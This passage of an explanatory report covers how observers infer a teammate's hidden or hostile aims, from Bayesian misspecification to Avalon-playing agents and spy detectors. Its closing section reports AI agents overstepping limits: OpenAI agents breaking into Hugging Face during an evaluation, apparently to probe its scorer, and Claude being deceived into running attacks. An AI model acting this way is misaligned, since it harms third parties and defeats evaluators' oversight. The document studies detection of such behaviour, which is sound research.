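Suppose a teammate doesn't care whether the team succeeds and clears an aisle when that is convenient, which is half the time. This free-rider gains nothing from the team's failure, so it isn't an adversary. With β = 2, its behaviour has a divergence of 0.43 from each hypothesis, so the running sum has no tendency to rise or fall.

As with the earlier teammate that blocked half of all aisles at random, an observer who starts at even odds and stops at 99 to 1 takes nine steps on average to reach a verdict that is equally likely to go either way. The lead changes by one at each step, with equal probability in either direction, so its square grows by 1 per step on average and takes an average of nine steps to reach 9, the square of the required lead of three. The observer accuses half of all free-riders and clears the other half, each time with a stated confidence of 99.75%.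 Requiring a lead of six raises the average wait to 36 steps without changing this even split.

An observer that keeps watching becomes more confident but not more accurate. It is more than 99% sure of one hypothesis or the other in 76% of cases after 100 steps and in 98% after 10,000, but the hypothesis it favours keeps changing.

With a realistic prior of 1%, the observer keeps watching until it sees a lead of five blocks. About 62% of free-riders reach that lead within 100 steps, and all of them would eventually.

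### A saboteur with a narrow aim

An adversary can benefit from the same weakness. Suppose a teammate wants only aisle 9 blocked, because it leads to the fire door. One step in 20 takes place in aisle 9. The teammate blocks that aisle 88% of the time and behaves like an honest member in every other aisle. The observer has only the usual two hypotheses, that the teammate is cooperative everywhere or hostile everywhere.

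On average, the sum rises by 1.52 at each step in aisle 9 and falls by 1.52 at each step elsewhere, so overall it falls by 1.37 per step. After 20 steps, the odds in favour of cooperation are typically hundreds of billions to one. The hostile hypothesis would fit the teammate's behaviour better only if the teammate worked against the team in more than half of all situations.

The relevant distance is an average over situations, weighted by how often each occurs, and the observer may be able to change those weights. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) studies learners whose actions affect what they observe, and weights the divergence by how often the learner takes each action. If the team sent this saboteur to aisle 9 three times out of four, the observer would become certain that it was hostile everywhere. That belief would also be wrong, but acting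 on it would protect the fire door.

### Three ways of combining the evidence

Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, analyse when an observer's beliefs become correct. Their hypotheses are types, each of which is a complete rule for choosing actions. A teammate may keep one type throughout or draw a new one at every step, and beliefs are correct if they match the probabilities with which it has each type. The three methods they compare differ in how they calculate the likelihood of a record:

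- The product posterior multiplies the probabilities of all the teammate's actions under a type, as in the aisle example.
- The sum posterior adds these probabilities.
- The correlated posterior considers combinations of types for several teammates. At each step it multiplies the probabilities of their actions, and it then adds the results over the steps.

If the teammate keeps one type and the observer gives every listed type some prior probability, the product posterior eventually predicts the teammate's actions correctly, but it may not identify the type. In one of their examples, two types respond to an uncooperative partner by refusing all further cooperation, one with probability 0.1 and the other with probability 0.5. Once the teammate starts refusing, both types act the same way, so the observer never learns which one it faced.

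The product posterior fails if the teammate switches between types that never err. Suppose one type always clears and the other always blocks. Once the teammate has done both, each type has a likelihood of zero and the posterior is undefined. The sum posterior still converges to the true proportions in this case.

However, the sum posterior can be wrong when different types can choose the same action. Suppose a teammate always clears, and the list contains that type and another that clears half the time. The first type's likelihood grows by 1 per step and the second's by 0.5, so the observer ends up giving the wrong type a probability of one third. Albrecht and colleagues prove that the sum posterior converges to the right answer if, in the long run, the types stop choosing the same actions and stop acting randomly.

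Neither condition holds in the aisle example. With β = 2, the sum posterior would leave a cooperative teammate at a 21% probability of hostility indefinitely, and the free-rider at 50%. The 50% figure is less misleading than near-certainty, but the observer would also reach it for a teammate that was loyal half the time and hostile the other half.

The correlated posterior matters when teammates coordinate. Suppose two workers take turns to sabotage, so that exactly one is hostile at any time, and each type always acts in its own way. The sum posterior treats the workers separately and gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter, including the two that never occur. The correlated posterior converges to one half for each of the two real combinations, under the same conditions as the sum posterior. However, it needs a probability for every combination, and the number of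 combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team. Ten teammates with three possible types each require 59,049 probabilities, compared with 30 when teammates are treated separately.

All these guarantees assume that the list includes every true type. In experiments where it did, with ten types listed, the method often identified the true one within three to five rounds.

### When a wrong list is good enough

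An incomplete list of hypotheses does no harm if the team still makes the right decision. Suppose inspecting an aisle after the teammate has left lowers the team's score by 0.3, and an unnoticed block lowers it by 1. The team should then inspect if the teammate blocks more than 30% of aisles. If a free-rider blocks between 30% and 60% of aisles, the team will correctly inspect if it mistakes the free-rider for a saboteur, but not if it mistakes it for a cooperative member. But if replacing a worker is worthwhile only when it blocks more than 60% of aisles, a team that mistakes this free-rider for a saboteur will wrongly replace it.

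Albrecht and colleagues study whether an agent can still complete its task when its hypotheses about a partner are wrong. In their example, the partner alternates between left and right, starting with left, and the agent succeeds as soon as it makes the same choice as the partner. The agent considers two types of partner, one that always goes right and one that repeats left, right, right. Each type is wrong about half the time, but both correctly predict that the partner will go right at the second step, so the agent succeeds by then however it weighs the two types. If the agent's only hypothesis is that the partner alternates starting with right, it makes the opposite choice every time and never succeeds, though it always expects to. Albrecht and colleagues call such a set of hypotheses critical. One remedy is to add a type that learns the partner's behaviour from its past choices.

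They also compare the agent with an ideal one that always knows the true types. Their strongest guarantee is that the agent completes the task within any given time with the same probability as the ideal one. This holds if there is a probabilistic bisimulation between the two agents' processes. It requires that the states can be grouped so that both processes move between the groups with the same probabilities, even if the agents take different actions.

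Programs can check for a bisimulation, but the check requires a description of the true types, which an observer of an unknown saboteur doesn't have. The analysis also considers only whether the task is completed, so a teammate that steals from the warehouse while every crate arrives on time would count as harmless.

### A hypothesis for everything else

The most direct fix is to add a catch-all hypothesis for every objective the observer hasn't listed. To apply Bayes' rule, the observer must then assign each action a probability under that hypothesis, and there is no obvious way to choose these probabilities.

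Suppose the observer gives cooperation a prior of 98%, hostility 1% and the catch-all 1%, and then sees 10 blocks and 10 clearings. The result depends on what the catch-all predicts:

| What the catch-all assumes | Its probability afterwards |
|---|---|
| Blocking and clearing are equally likely | 98% |
| The teammate has a fixed blocking rate, and all rates are equally likely | 94% |
| Clearing and ten different ways of blocking are all equally likely | 0.1% |

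In the last row, the observer has only described blocking in more detail, distinguishing ten ways of doing it, for example by which object is in the way. Its other hypotheses treat the ten ways alike. The catch-all now assigns a 91% probability to blocking, so it no longer fits a free-rider, and the observer is again 99% sure that the teammate is cooperative.

The second row is similar to a procedure in *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values*, which puts half the probability on a fair coin and spreads the other half evenly over all possible biases. This approach is more flexible than assuming a particular rate, but the observer needs more observations before the flexibility helps. The next table shows roughly how long an observer needs to detect the saboteur of aisle 9, if the odds start at 99 to 1 in favour of cooperation and the observer stops when they reach 99 to 1 against it.

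| The alternative to cooperation | Steps needed |
|---|---|
| Wants aisle 9 blocked | 130 |
| Has an unknown blocking rate in each aisle | 500 |
| Has one unknown blocking rate for all aisles | 2,000 |
| Hostile in every aisle | almost never detected |

Even when the observer correctly assigns a teammate to the catch-all hypothesis, it learns only that the teammate's behaviour doesn't fit the listed objectives. The teammate could be a free-rider, a clumsy loyal member or a saboteur, so the observer still has to find out which.

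### A continuous range of objectives

The observer could also replace the two objectives with a continuous range. Let w be the value the teammate puts on clearing an aisle, from −1 to 1. If a free-rider clears half of 100 aisles, the observer estimates w at 0, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to 0.2, and correctly concludes that the teammate hardly cares whether aisles are cleared. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* confirms that the false certainty in the example with rates of 20% and 80% disappears if the observer also considers every rate in between.

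That works only if the hypotheses in the range differ in the right respect. The saboteur of aisle 9 clears about 84% of all aisles, so the observer would estimate w at 0.84 and mistake the saboteur for a loyal but slightly half-hearted member. Giving each aisle its own value solves this case, but the saboteur might instead care about the time of day or who is on shift. In the paper's regression experiments, standard Bayesian methods failed even though the range of models was continuous. To learn as fast as it would with a correct model, the observer generally needs a set of models that includes every mixture of the models in it, which is often impractical.

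A continuous range also creates ties. Berk's theorem doesn't choose between explanations that fit equally well, but Jin (2026) shows in *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* that belief then concentrates on those that require fewer coincidences and in which the coincidences need to hold less exactly. In one example, a worker with a poor career could have no ability, which takes one coincidence, or could have ability that circumstances exactly cancel out, which takes two. Both fit the data, but the worker comes to believe the first. The tie between loyal, selfish and hostile workers at the wide door remains, because all three explanations depend on the same coincidence, namely that the worker's liking for the door and its attitude to the team add up to the observed advantage.

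### Proposing goals during observation

People usually think of possible goals as they watch someone act and drop those that stop making sense, rather than starting with a full list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues, 2024) models this process and tests the model on 16 scenarios in which an agent stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. The goal could be any English word of three to eight letters that the blocks could spell, which left between 145 and 807 candidates.

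At each step, the model proposes words that would complete a partly built tower, based on which letters tend to occur together. It then weighs all its hypotheses by inverse planning and keeps only a few. For example, after seeing *i* placed on *nk*, it may propose *pink*. If the agent then puts *t* on top of *p*, the model drops *pink*, because an agent spelling that word would not bury a letter it needed.

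The table shows the average probability the model assigned to the true word, with and without the inverse-planning check. Each proposal completed either the tower the agent had just added to or a tower picked at random, with a preference for towers that looked like words.

| Hypotheses kept | Latest tower, unchecked | Latest tower, checked | Random tower, unchecked | Random tower, checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
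| 2 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.16 |

The check helped most when the proposals were poor. With it, the model was about as accurate as exact inference over every candidate word, with a fraction of the computation. When 100 people did the same task, their guesses were most like those of a version of the model that kept just two hypotheses, and misleading early clues threw both off. In one scenario, the first few letters suggested *atom* and *custom*, and both people and the model stuck with those words.

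This test was open-ended only in that the observer had no short list of goals. The true goal was always to spell an English word, and the model drew its prior from a dictionary, so its hypotheses did not include spelling nonsense or hiding a block from somebody else. The observer also proposes goals based on what is familiar. If it learns which goals go together from a team of honest workers, it will rarely, if ever, propose sabotage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest extracting this kind of knowledge from language models, which might cover a wider range of motives.

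Research that learns how agents behave from recordings mostly still assumes a closed, known set of goals. Elhadad and colleagues call this assumption standard in their field and a limitation of GRAIL, and say that recognising goals outside the set would require detecting novelty or discovering new goals. Listing more goals in advance makes each one harder to recognise. When GRAIL's cloning version was given the first 10% of an inefficient agent's route, its F1 score was 0.80 with two possible goals, 0.59 with four and 0.42 with six.

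### A warning when nothing fits

An observer can also look for signs that its list of hypotheses is inadequate without trying to extend it. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020) has a robot estimate the rationality parameter β together with the person's objective, and treats β as a measure of confidence in the robot's hypotheses. The estimate should be high if one of the hypotheses explains what the person does and low if none does, in which case the robot should also spread its belief evenly across them. The researchers set out to test these predictions with human demonstrations and corrections of a robot arm.

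In the aisle example, the warning works for the free-rider but not for everyone. With plenty of data, the observer would reach these estimates:

| Teammate | Best-fitting objective | Estimated β |
|---|---|---|
| Loyal and reliable | Cooperative | 2 |
| Loyal but clumsy | Cooperative | 0.2 |
| Free-rider | Neither | 0 |
| Saboteur of aisle 9 | Cooperative | 1.7 |
| Loyal, but believes blocking helps | Hostile | 2 |

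A free-rider and a clumsy colleague can both receive a low estimate, and a high estimate can hide either sabotage or an innocent mistake. The hypothesis test and the ℵ-IPOMDP described earlier evaluate each hypothesis separately and can reject them all, but their results also depend on which features of the behaviour they measure.

The observer can do better by checking the fit in each situation separately. In aisle 9 alone, the saboteur's estimated β under the cooperative hypothesis would be −2, meaning it reliably does the opposite of what a loyal member would do there. After three visits to each of 20 aisles, there is a 68% chance that the observer has seen it block aisle 9 every time. Only about 3% of honest teammates would have blocked any aisle on all three visits. If the observer also splits the record into four shifts, in case the saboteur acts only at night, the observer needs four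 times as many steps, and the share of honest teammates who block some aisle on all three visits in a shift rises to about 13%.

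## Teammates who hide their aim: hidden-role games and AI agents

A saboteur who blocks aisle 9 only at night may do so because nobody checks the aisles then. Most of the methods so far assume that a teammate behaves the same way whether or not it is being watched. If a teammate chooses its actions partly to influence what the observer concludes, the observer also has to work out how the teammate expects those actions to be interpreted. Researchers study this problem mainly with hidden-role games, in which some players secretly belong to the opposing side and win by avoiding discovery.

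### Who knows what in Avalon

*Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) describes DeepRole, a program that plays The Resistance: Avalon, one of the most popular hidden-role games. In the five-player version, three players belong to the Resistance and two are spies. The spies know each other, but an ordinary Resistance player knows only its own role.

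In each round, a player proposes two or three people for a mission and everyone votes openly on the proposal. If a majority approves, the chosen players secretly vote for the mission to succeed or fail. Resistance players must vote for success, but spies may vote either way, and a single vote for failure makes the mission fail. The players learn how many fail votes there were but not who cast them. The Resistance wins after three successful missions, and the spies win after three failed missions or five rejected proposals in a row.

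One Resistance player, Merlin, knows every role but must use this knowledge carefully. If the Resistance completes three missions, a spy called the Assassin guesses who Merlin is, and a correct guess wins the game for the spies. Merlin therefore has something to hide despite being loyal, and an observer who treats all concealment as a sign of treachery will suspect the team's best-informed member.

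### A failed mission as evidence

Suppose the observer is an ordinary Resistance player and the others are B, C, D and E. If we ignore Merlin and the Assassin, the two spies are equally likely to be any of six pairs. B and C go on the first mission, which fails with one fail vote. At least one of them must be a spy, so the observer can rule out the pair D and E.

To compare the other five pairs, the observer needs to know how often spies sabotage. Suppose a spy on a mission votes for failure 80% of the time, independently of any other spy. If only one of B and C is a spy, the probability of exactly one fail vote is 0.8. If both are spies, it is 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32, because one of them must have voted for success. The observer goes on the second mission with B and D, and there are no fail votes. Each spy in the group would have voted for success with probability 0.2.

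The table shows the probability of each pair. In the last column, the observer assumes that spies sabotage the second mission only 20% of the time.

| Spies | At the start | After the first mission | After the second | After the second, if spies are cautious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B and C | 17% | 9% | 5% | 9% |
| B and D | 17% | 23% | 3% | 18% |
| B and E | 17% | 23% | 13% | 22% |
| C and D | 17% | 23% | 13% | 22% |
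| C and E | 17% | 23% | 66% | 28% |
| D and E | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The first mission raises the probability that B is a spy only from 50% to 55%, and does the same for C. But it also means that if the observer later learns that B is loyal, C must be a spy. After the second mission, C is a spy with probability 84% and E with probability 79%. E's probability is high even though E has not been on a mission, because there are exactly two spies, so evidence that B and D are loyal is also evidence that C and E are spies.

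If the observer thinks spies would have been cautious on the second mission, these figures fall to 60% and 51%. The votes are the same in both cases, so only the observer's assumption about the spies' strategy explains the difference.

### How DeepRole infers and plans

DeepRole keeps a probability for every full assignment of roles. There are 10 possible pairs of spies, 2 choices of Assassin within the pair and 3 choices of Merlin among the rest, which makes 60 assignments. For an assignment ρ (rho) and a history of play h, the belief is:

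belief(ρ | h) ∝ prior(ρ) × consistent(ρ, h) × Π P(moves of player i | what i would know under ρ)

The product runs over the five players. The middle term is 0 if the history rules out the assignment and 1 otherwise. It is needed because the program computes each player's probabilities separately. If B and C were both loyal, each would have voted for success with probability 1, so the mission could not have failed. But multiplying those two probabilities gives 1, which doesn't rule out the assignment.

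The move probabilities come from a planning method called counterfactual regret minimisation. The program plays the current position against itself many times. After each pass, it calculates how much better every player would have done with each alternative move, then makes the better moves more likely in the next pass. It works out the strategies of spies and Resistance players together, so the spies' strategy accounts for how the others will interpret it.

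Serrino and colleagues calculate that Avalon has at least 10⁵⁶ situations that a player could tell apart, too many for DeepRole to search to the end of the game. The program therefore searches only a short way ahead, and a neural network then estimates the probability of a Resistance win under each of the 60 assignments. DeepRole has 45 such networks, one for each stage of the game. The researchers trained them from the last stage backwards, so that each could learn from the networks for later stages.

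In simulated games, DeepRole did better as the fifth player than any of five other programs whenever at least two of the other four players were also DeepRole. A version without the consistency check or the special network layer for win probabilities was weaker than the full program.

The researchers then put DeepRole on a website where people play Avalon. The table gives the win rate of a player who joined four others.

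| Other four players | Fifth player's side | Fifth player is DeepRole | Fifth player is human |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole | Resistance | 34.4% | 25.6% |
| DeepRole | Spies | 65.6% | 57.8% |
| Humans | Resistance | 51.4% | 40.3% |
| Humans | Spies | 67.4% | 59.7% |

DeepRole did better than a human in all four cases, although it had learned only from playing itself and neither read nor wrote chat messages. The evidence is weakest for the case where detection matters most, in which DeepRole joined four humans on the Resistance side. It played only 37 such games, and the standard error of its win rate is 8.2 percentage points, so chance could explain its lead of 11 points. Win rates are also an imperfect measure of detection, since the spies can win by naming Merlin even after the other players have identified both spies.

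DeepRole's beliefs provide more direct evidence. In games with four humans where it played for the Resistance and three missions succeeded, its belief quickly settled on the true spies. When three missions failed, it was often because DeepRole had reached the wrong conclusion about who the spies were.

### What equilibrium analysis adds

A simpler game shows why an observer can't just look up how often spies sabotage. Suppose a team is hiring someone to guard its fuse box, half the candidates are hostile, and each works a trial shift first. A hostile candidate who sabotages the trial gains 1 but is not hired. One who works honestly and is hired can then cut the power and gain 3. The team gains 1 by hiring a loyal candidate and loses 2 by hiring a hostile one, so it should hire only if the probability that the candidate is hostile is below one third.

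If the team trusted everyone who completed the trial honestly, every hostile candidate would complete it honestly, and a clean trial would leave the probability of hostility at 50%. The team would then be wrong to trust anyone. If the team trusted nobody, hostile candidates would have no reason not to sabotage the trial, so all of them would. A clean trial would then prove loyalty, and the team would be wrong to distrust a candidate who had one.

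The only equilibrium is between these extremes. Hostile candidates sabotage half of their trials, so a clean trial lowers the probability that a candidate is hostile from one half to one third. The team hires one in three candidates with clean trials. A hostile candidate then has an expected payoff of 1 whether or not it sabotages its trial, and the team is indifferent between hiring and rejecting a candidate with a clean trial.

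If cutting the power were worth 6 instead of 3, the team would hire only one in six, but hostile candidates would still sabotage half of their trials. Their sabotage rate depends on the team's payoffs because it has to keep the team undecided about hiring. If hiring a hostile candidate cost the team 5 instead of 2, the team would hire only if the probability of hostility was below one sixth. Hostile candidates would then sabotage 80% of their trials, because otherwise a clean trial would not reassure the team enough to hire anyone. An observer who still assumed a rate of 50% would underestimate how strong a clean trial is as evidence that a candidate is not hostile.

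An observer who assumes an equilibrium doesn't have to guess how many levels deep the adversary's reasoning goes. But real adversaries may not play an equilibrium, or may play a different one from the one the observer assumes. Counterfactual regret minimisation is also guaranteed to reach an equilibrium only in games where two players have directly opposed interests, so DeepRole's success with five players is an experimental finding that the guarantee doesn't cover.

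An agent being observed can also benefit from considering what others will infer. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) report that agents trained to consider their effect on others' beliefs won up to 56% of games in a version of Avalon, compared with 34% for agents trained only on the game's rewards. However, all the opponents had trained alongside them.

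### Guarding a target against an attacker who knows

In the earlier examples of goal recognition, an agent headed for its goal by a nearly efficient route. Ang, Chan and colleagues, in *Game-theoretic Goal Recognition Models with Applications to Security Domains*, argue that this is unrealistic if a defender will use the inference to stop the agent. The agent then has to weigh the length of its route against how early the route reveals its goal.

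The model is a game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The attacker knows its target, while the defender knows only the possible targets and their probabilities. At each step the attacker moves and the defender chooses one target to protect, but the attacker can't see which one. The attacker loses d for every step, plus q whenever the defender is protecting the attacker's actual target, and receives a reward when it reaches that target.

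Suppose there are two equally likely targets. The shortest route to either takes six steps, and the first step reveals which one the attacker wants. A longer route takes eight steps but leaves the defender guessing until the last one. Guessing is right half the time, so the attacker's expected costs are:

shortest route = 6d + 0.5q + 5q

longer route = 8d + 3.5q + q

With d = 1 and q = 1, the shortest route costs 11.5 and the longer one 12.5, so the attacker goes straight to its target. With q = 4, the costs are 28 and 26, so the attacker takes the longer route. Stronger protection makes the attacker's movements less informative. The defender is still better off because it has raised the attacker's costs, but it can't expect to recognise targets as early as before.

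Strategies that depend on the whole history of moves are too numerous to compute. Ang and colleagues therefore limit the defender to strategies that depend only on the attacker's current position, which turns the problem into a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation that computers solve efficiently. The defender therefore ignores the attacker's trajectory, the main source of evidence in ordinary goal recognition. To use the trajectory, the defender would have to know how an attacker with each target would have moved from the start, which is part of what it is trying to work out. It is an open question whether the best strategies in this kind of game can ignore history.

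The defender may also block some routes before the game begins. Ang and colleagues choose the blocks that give the defender the best result when both sides play well. They don't use worst-case distinctiveness, the measure from goal recognition design, because it assumes the attacker takes the shortest route.

### Combining actions with talk

Avalon players argue, accuse and defend themselves, but DeepRole ignored all of this conversation. Language models can follow it but have to judge how much to believe. In *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models*, Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues (2025) keep evidence from what players say separate from evidence from what they do in the game. Their agent is called GRAIL, but this report calls it the graph agent to avoid confusion with an unrelated imitation-learning method of the same name. It plays a six-player version of Avalon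 without Merlin, always on the side of the four loyal players against two spies.

A neural network trained on records of more than 100,000 games estimates how likely each player is to be a spy from the missions, votes and outcomes so far. A probabilistic graph combines these estimates with the rule that there are exactly two spies. A language model then takes the chat and the current belief about each player as input, and outputs only whether the belief should be higher, lower or the same. The agent converts this output into a prior of 0.5 + b, 0.5 − b or 0.5, respectively, where b starts near zero and grows during the game.

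This limits how much talk can change the agent's estimate of who is a spy. With b = 0.1, for example, an answer of "higher" multiplies a player's odds of being a spy by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, however eloquent the accusation was.

Over 80 games against four kinds of opponent, a team of graph agents won 75%. A team using DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that reasons at length, won 71%, a difference of about three games. The graph agent wrote 184 tokens (pieces of words) per round, compared with 2,176 for DeepSeek-R1. Rahimirad and colleagues also measured what actions and talk contributed separately, over 40 games with language models of different sizes:

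| Parameters in the language model | Beliefs from actions only | Beliefs from talk only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 405 billion | 60% won | 42% won | 98% won |
| 70 billion | 60% won | 18% won | 72% won |
| 8 billion | 62% won | 2% won | 78% won |

Beliefs based on actions were equally useful at every model size, while beliefs based on talk were nearly useless with the smallest model. (For the smallest model with actions only, the paper's text gives 75% but its chart shows 62%.) The gains from combining them are harder to interpret, because with the 70-billion-parameter model, adding talk raised the win rate by 12 points but lowered the F1 score of the agent's beliefs from 0.79 to 0.75. Better detection therefore doesn't explain the extra wins.

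Talk can also do harm. When a language model ran the whole agent without a graph, the 405-billion-parameter model won 10% of games and the 70-billion-parameter model won 35%. In the chat logs, the larger model's loyal agents kept giving in to spies who asked to join the mission.

In a study with human players, loyal teams of three graph agents and one human won 10 of 15 games against two human spies. Teams with agents based on OpenAI's o4-mini won 4 of 15. The difference narrowly misses statistical significance (p = 0.054), but the graph agents also voted on proposed missions more accurately than the human loyal players did. Rahimirad and colleagues say the agents found it harder to settle on the roles of human opponents than on one another's.

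### Accusations and how often they are wrong

Saad, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AVCORP*, report how often detectors accuse the wrong players. They built a collection of 250 five-player games with 5,000 statements. In each game a loyal player, the investigator, has to name the two spies among the other four. Random guessing would name both spies correctly in 16.7% of games.

The mission results alone left one possible pair in 12 of the games. In the other 238, a random pick among the remaining pairs would be right 28.9% of the time. The collection's reference answers, which a language model produced from the full record of actions and talk, were right in 92.9% of these games. Saad and colleagues conclude that talk provided most of the evidence.

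That probably overstates what talk contributes, because an observer who picks at random among the possible pairs ignores the votes, the proposals and the successful missions. In the earlier example, five pairs were still possible after two missions, but one of them had a probability of 66%.

The statements were also unusually revealing. The language models that wrote them were told who the spies were and followed assigned tactics, many of which only spies could use. A second model chose between two candidate answers for each round, and when both met its criteria, it picked the one closer to the true roles. Two human annotators who did not know the roles made nearly the same choices in a sample, which suggests that favouring the true roles had little effect.

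Saad and colleagues trained a small language model as a detector and compared it with larger general-purpose models on 25 games it had not seen. The last two columns of the next table count accusations in every round, including early rounds with little evidence.

| Detector | Games with exactly the right pair at the end | Spies accused | Loyal players accused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, trained | 72% | 80% | 24% |
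| Same model, untrained | 48% | 35% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 72% | 80% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64% | 70% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56% | 63% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 48% | 62% | 36% |

Even the best detectors accused at least a fifth of the loyal players. The training objective made a large difference. With an earlier set of rewards, versions of the small model learned to name about three players per round. They caught 91% of the spies but accused 56% of the loyal players. One of those rewards gave partial credit to answers that named too many players.

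The researchers also tested the detectors on 20 six-player games between humans, with special roles. The best detector from the first test accused 64% of the spies, compared with 38% for the untrained model given the same instructions. But the detector also accused more of the loyal players (38%, compared with 26%). It named exactly the right pair in 7 of the 20 games, while the untrained model did so in 4. Training on machine-written talk thus helped the detector find human spies partly by making it more likely to accuse any player.

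### What a known number of traitors conceals

Avalon players know from the rules that there are exactly two spies, that nobody changes sides and that a loyal player never votes for failure, but few real teams know any of this.

In the first mission, B and C went out and there was one fail vote. Suppose instead that each has only a 1% chance of being hostile, independently of the other, and that loyal members cause a failure by mistake 10% of the time. The probability of exactly one failure is then 0.18 if both are loyal and 0.74 if one is hostile. Seeing one failure raises the probability that B is hostile from 1% to about 4%, whereas in the game it reached 55%. The failure no longer proves that either member is hostile, so learning that B is loyal would no longer prove that C is hostile.

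The detectors' accusations would also be much less reliable if hostile teammates were rare. If one teammate in a hundred were hostile, a detector that accuses 80% of hostile members and 24% of loyal ones would be right in only about 3% of its accusations. A detector that took this rarity into account would presumably accuse fewer people, but researchers can't use Avalon to measure how well it would adjust.

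The rules of these games also fix the players' possible motives. A player who sabotages a mission is a spy and wants the Resistance to lose. Outside a game, an investigator who knows what an agent did still has to work out why.

### Choosing between motives after an incident

Saad and colleagues cite a cyber-espionage campaign that Anthropic described in 2025. The attackers told Anthropic's model Claude that it was running defensive tests for a legitimate security firm, and it carried out their attacks. A deliberately malicious agent could have issued the same commands, so an investigator can't tell from the commands alone whether Claude was deceived. The investigator also needs a record of what the attackers told it, just as the observer of the pallet needed to know whether a colleague had heard about the change of aisles.

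In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an independent investigation of the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. METR judged that the agents' main motive seemed to be finding out how the scoring program worked, rather than stealing the answers to the evaluation.

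Either motive would explain the break-in, so an investigator needs other evidence to tell them apart, such as which files an agent opens once inside or what it tells other agents it is looking for. An agent may misdescribe its aims in these messages, but they are more credible if the agents didn't expect an investigator to read them.

Different agents may also have had different motives. Saad and colleagues, citing OpenAI's own account of the incident, write that agents don't reliably distrust a goal they receive from a deceptive agent. Some participants in a joint attack may therefore resemble the misinformed worker more than the saboteur.

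Neither of the motives that METR compared requires an agent to gain from the evaluators' failure, so neither makes it an adversarial teammate in the strict sense. An agent may break into another company's systems only because this helps it reach its own goal. METR's conclusion is also a judgement about a single incident. Researchers can count the mistakes in Avalon because the players reveal their cards at the end, but they have no such check on the motives of the agents that attacked Hugging Face.
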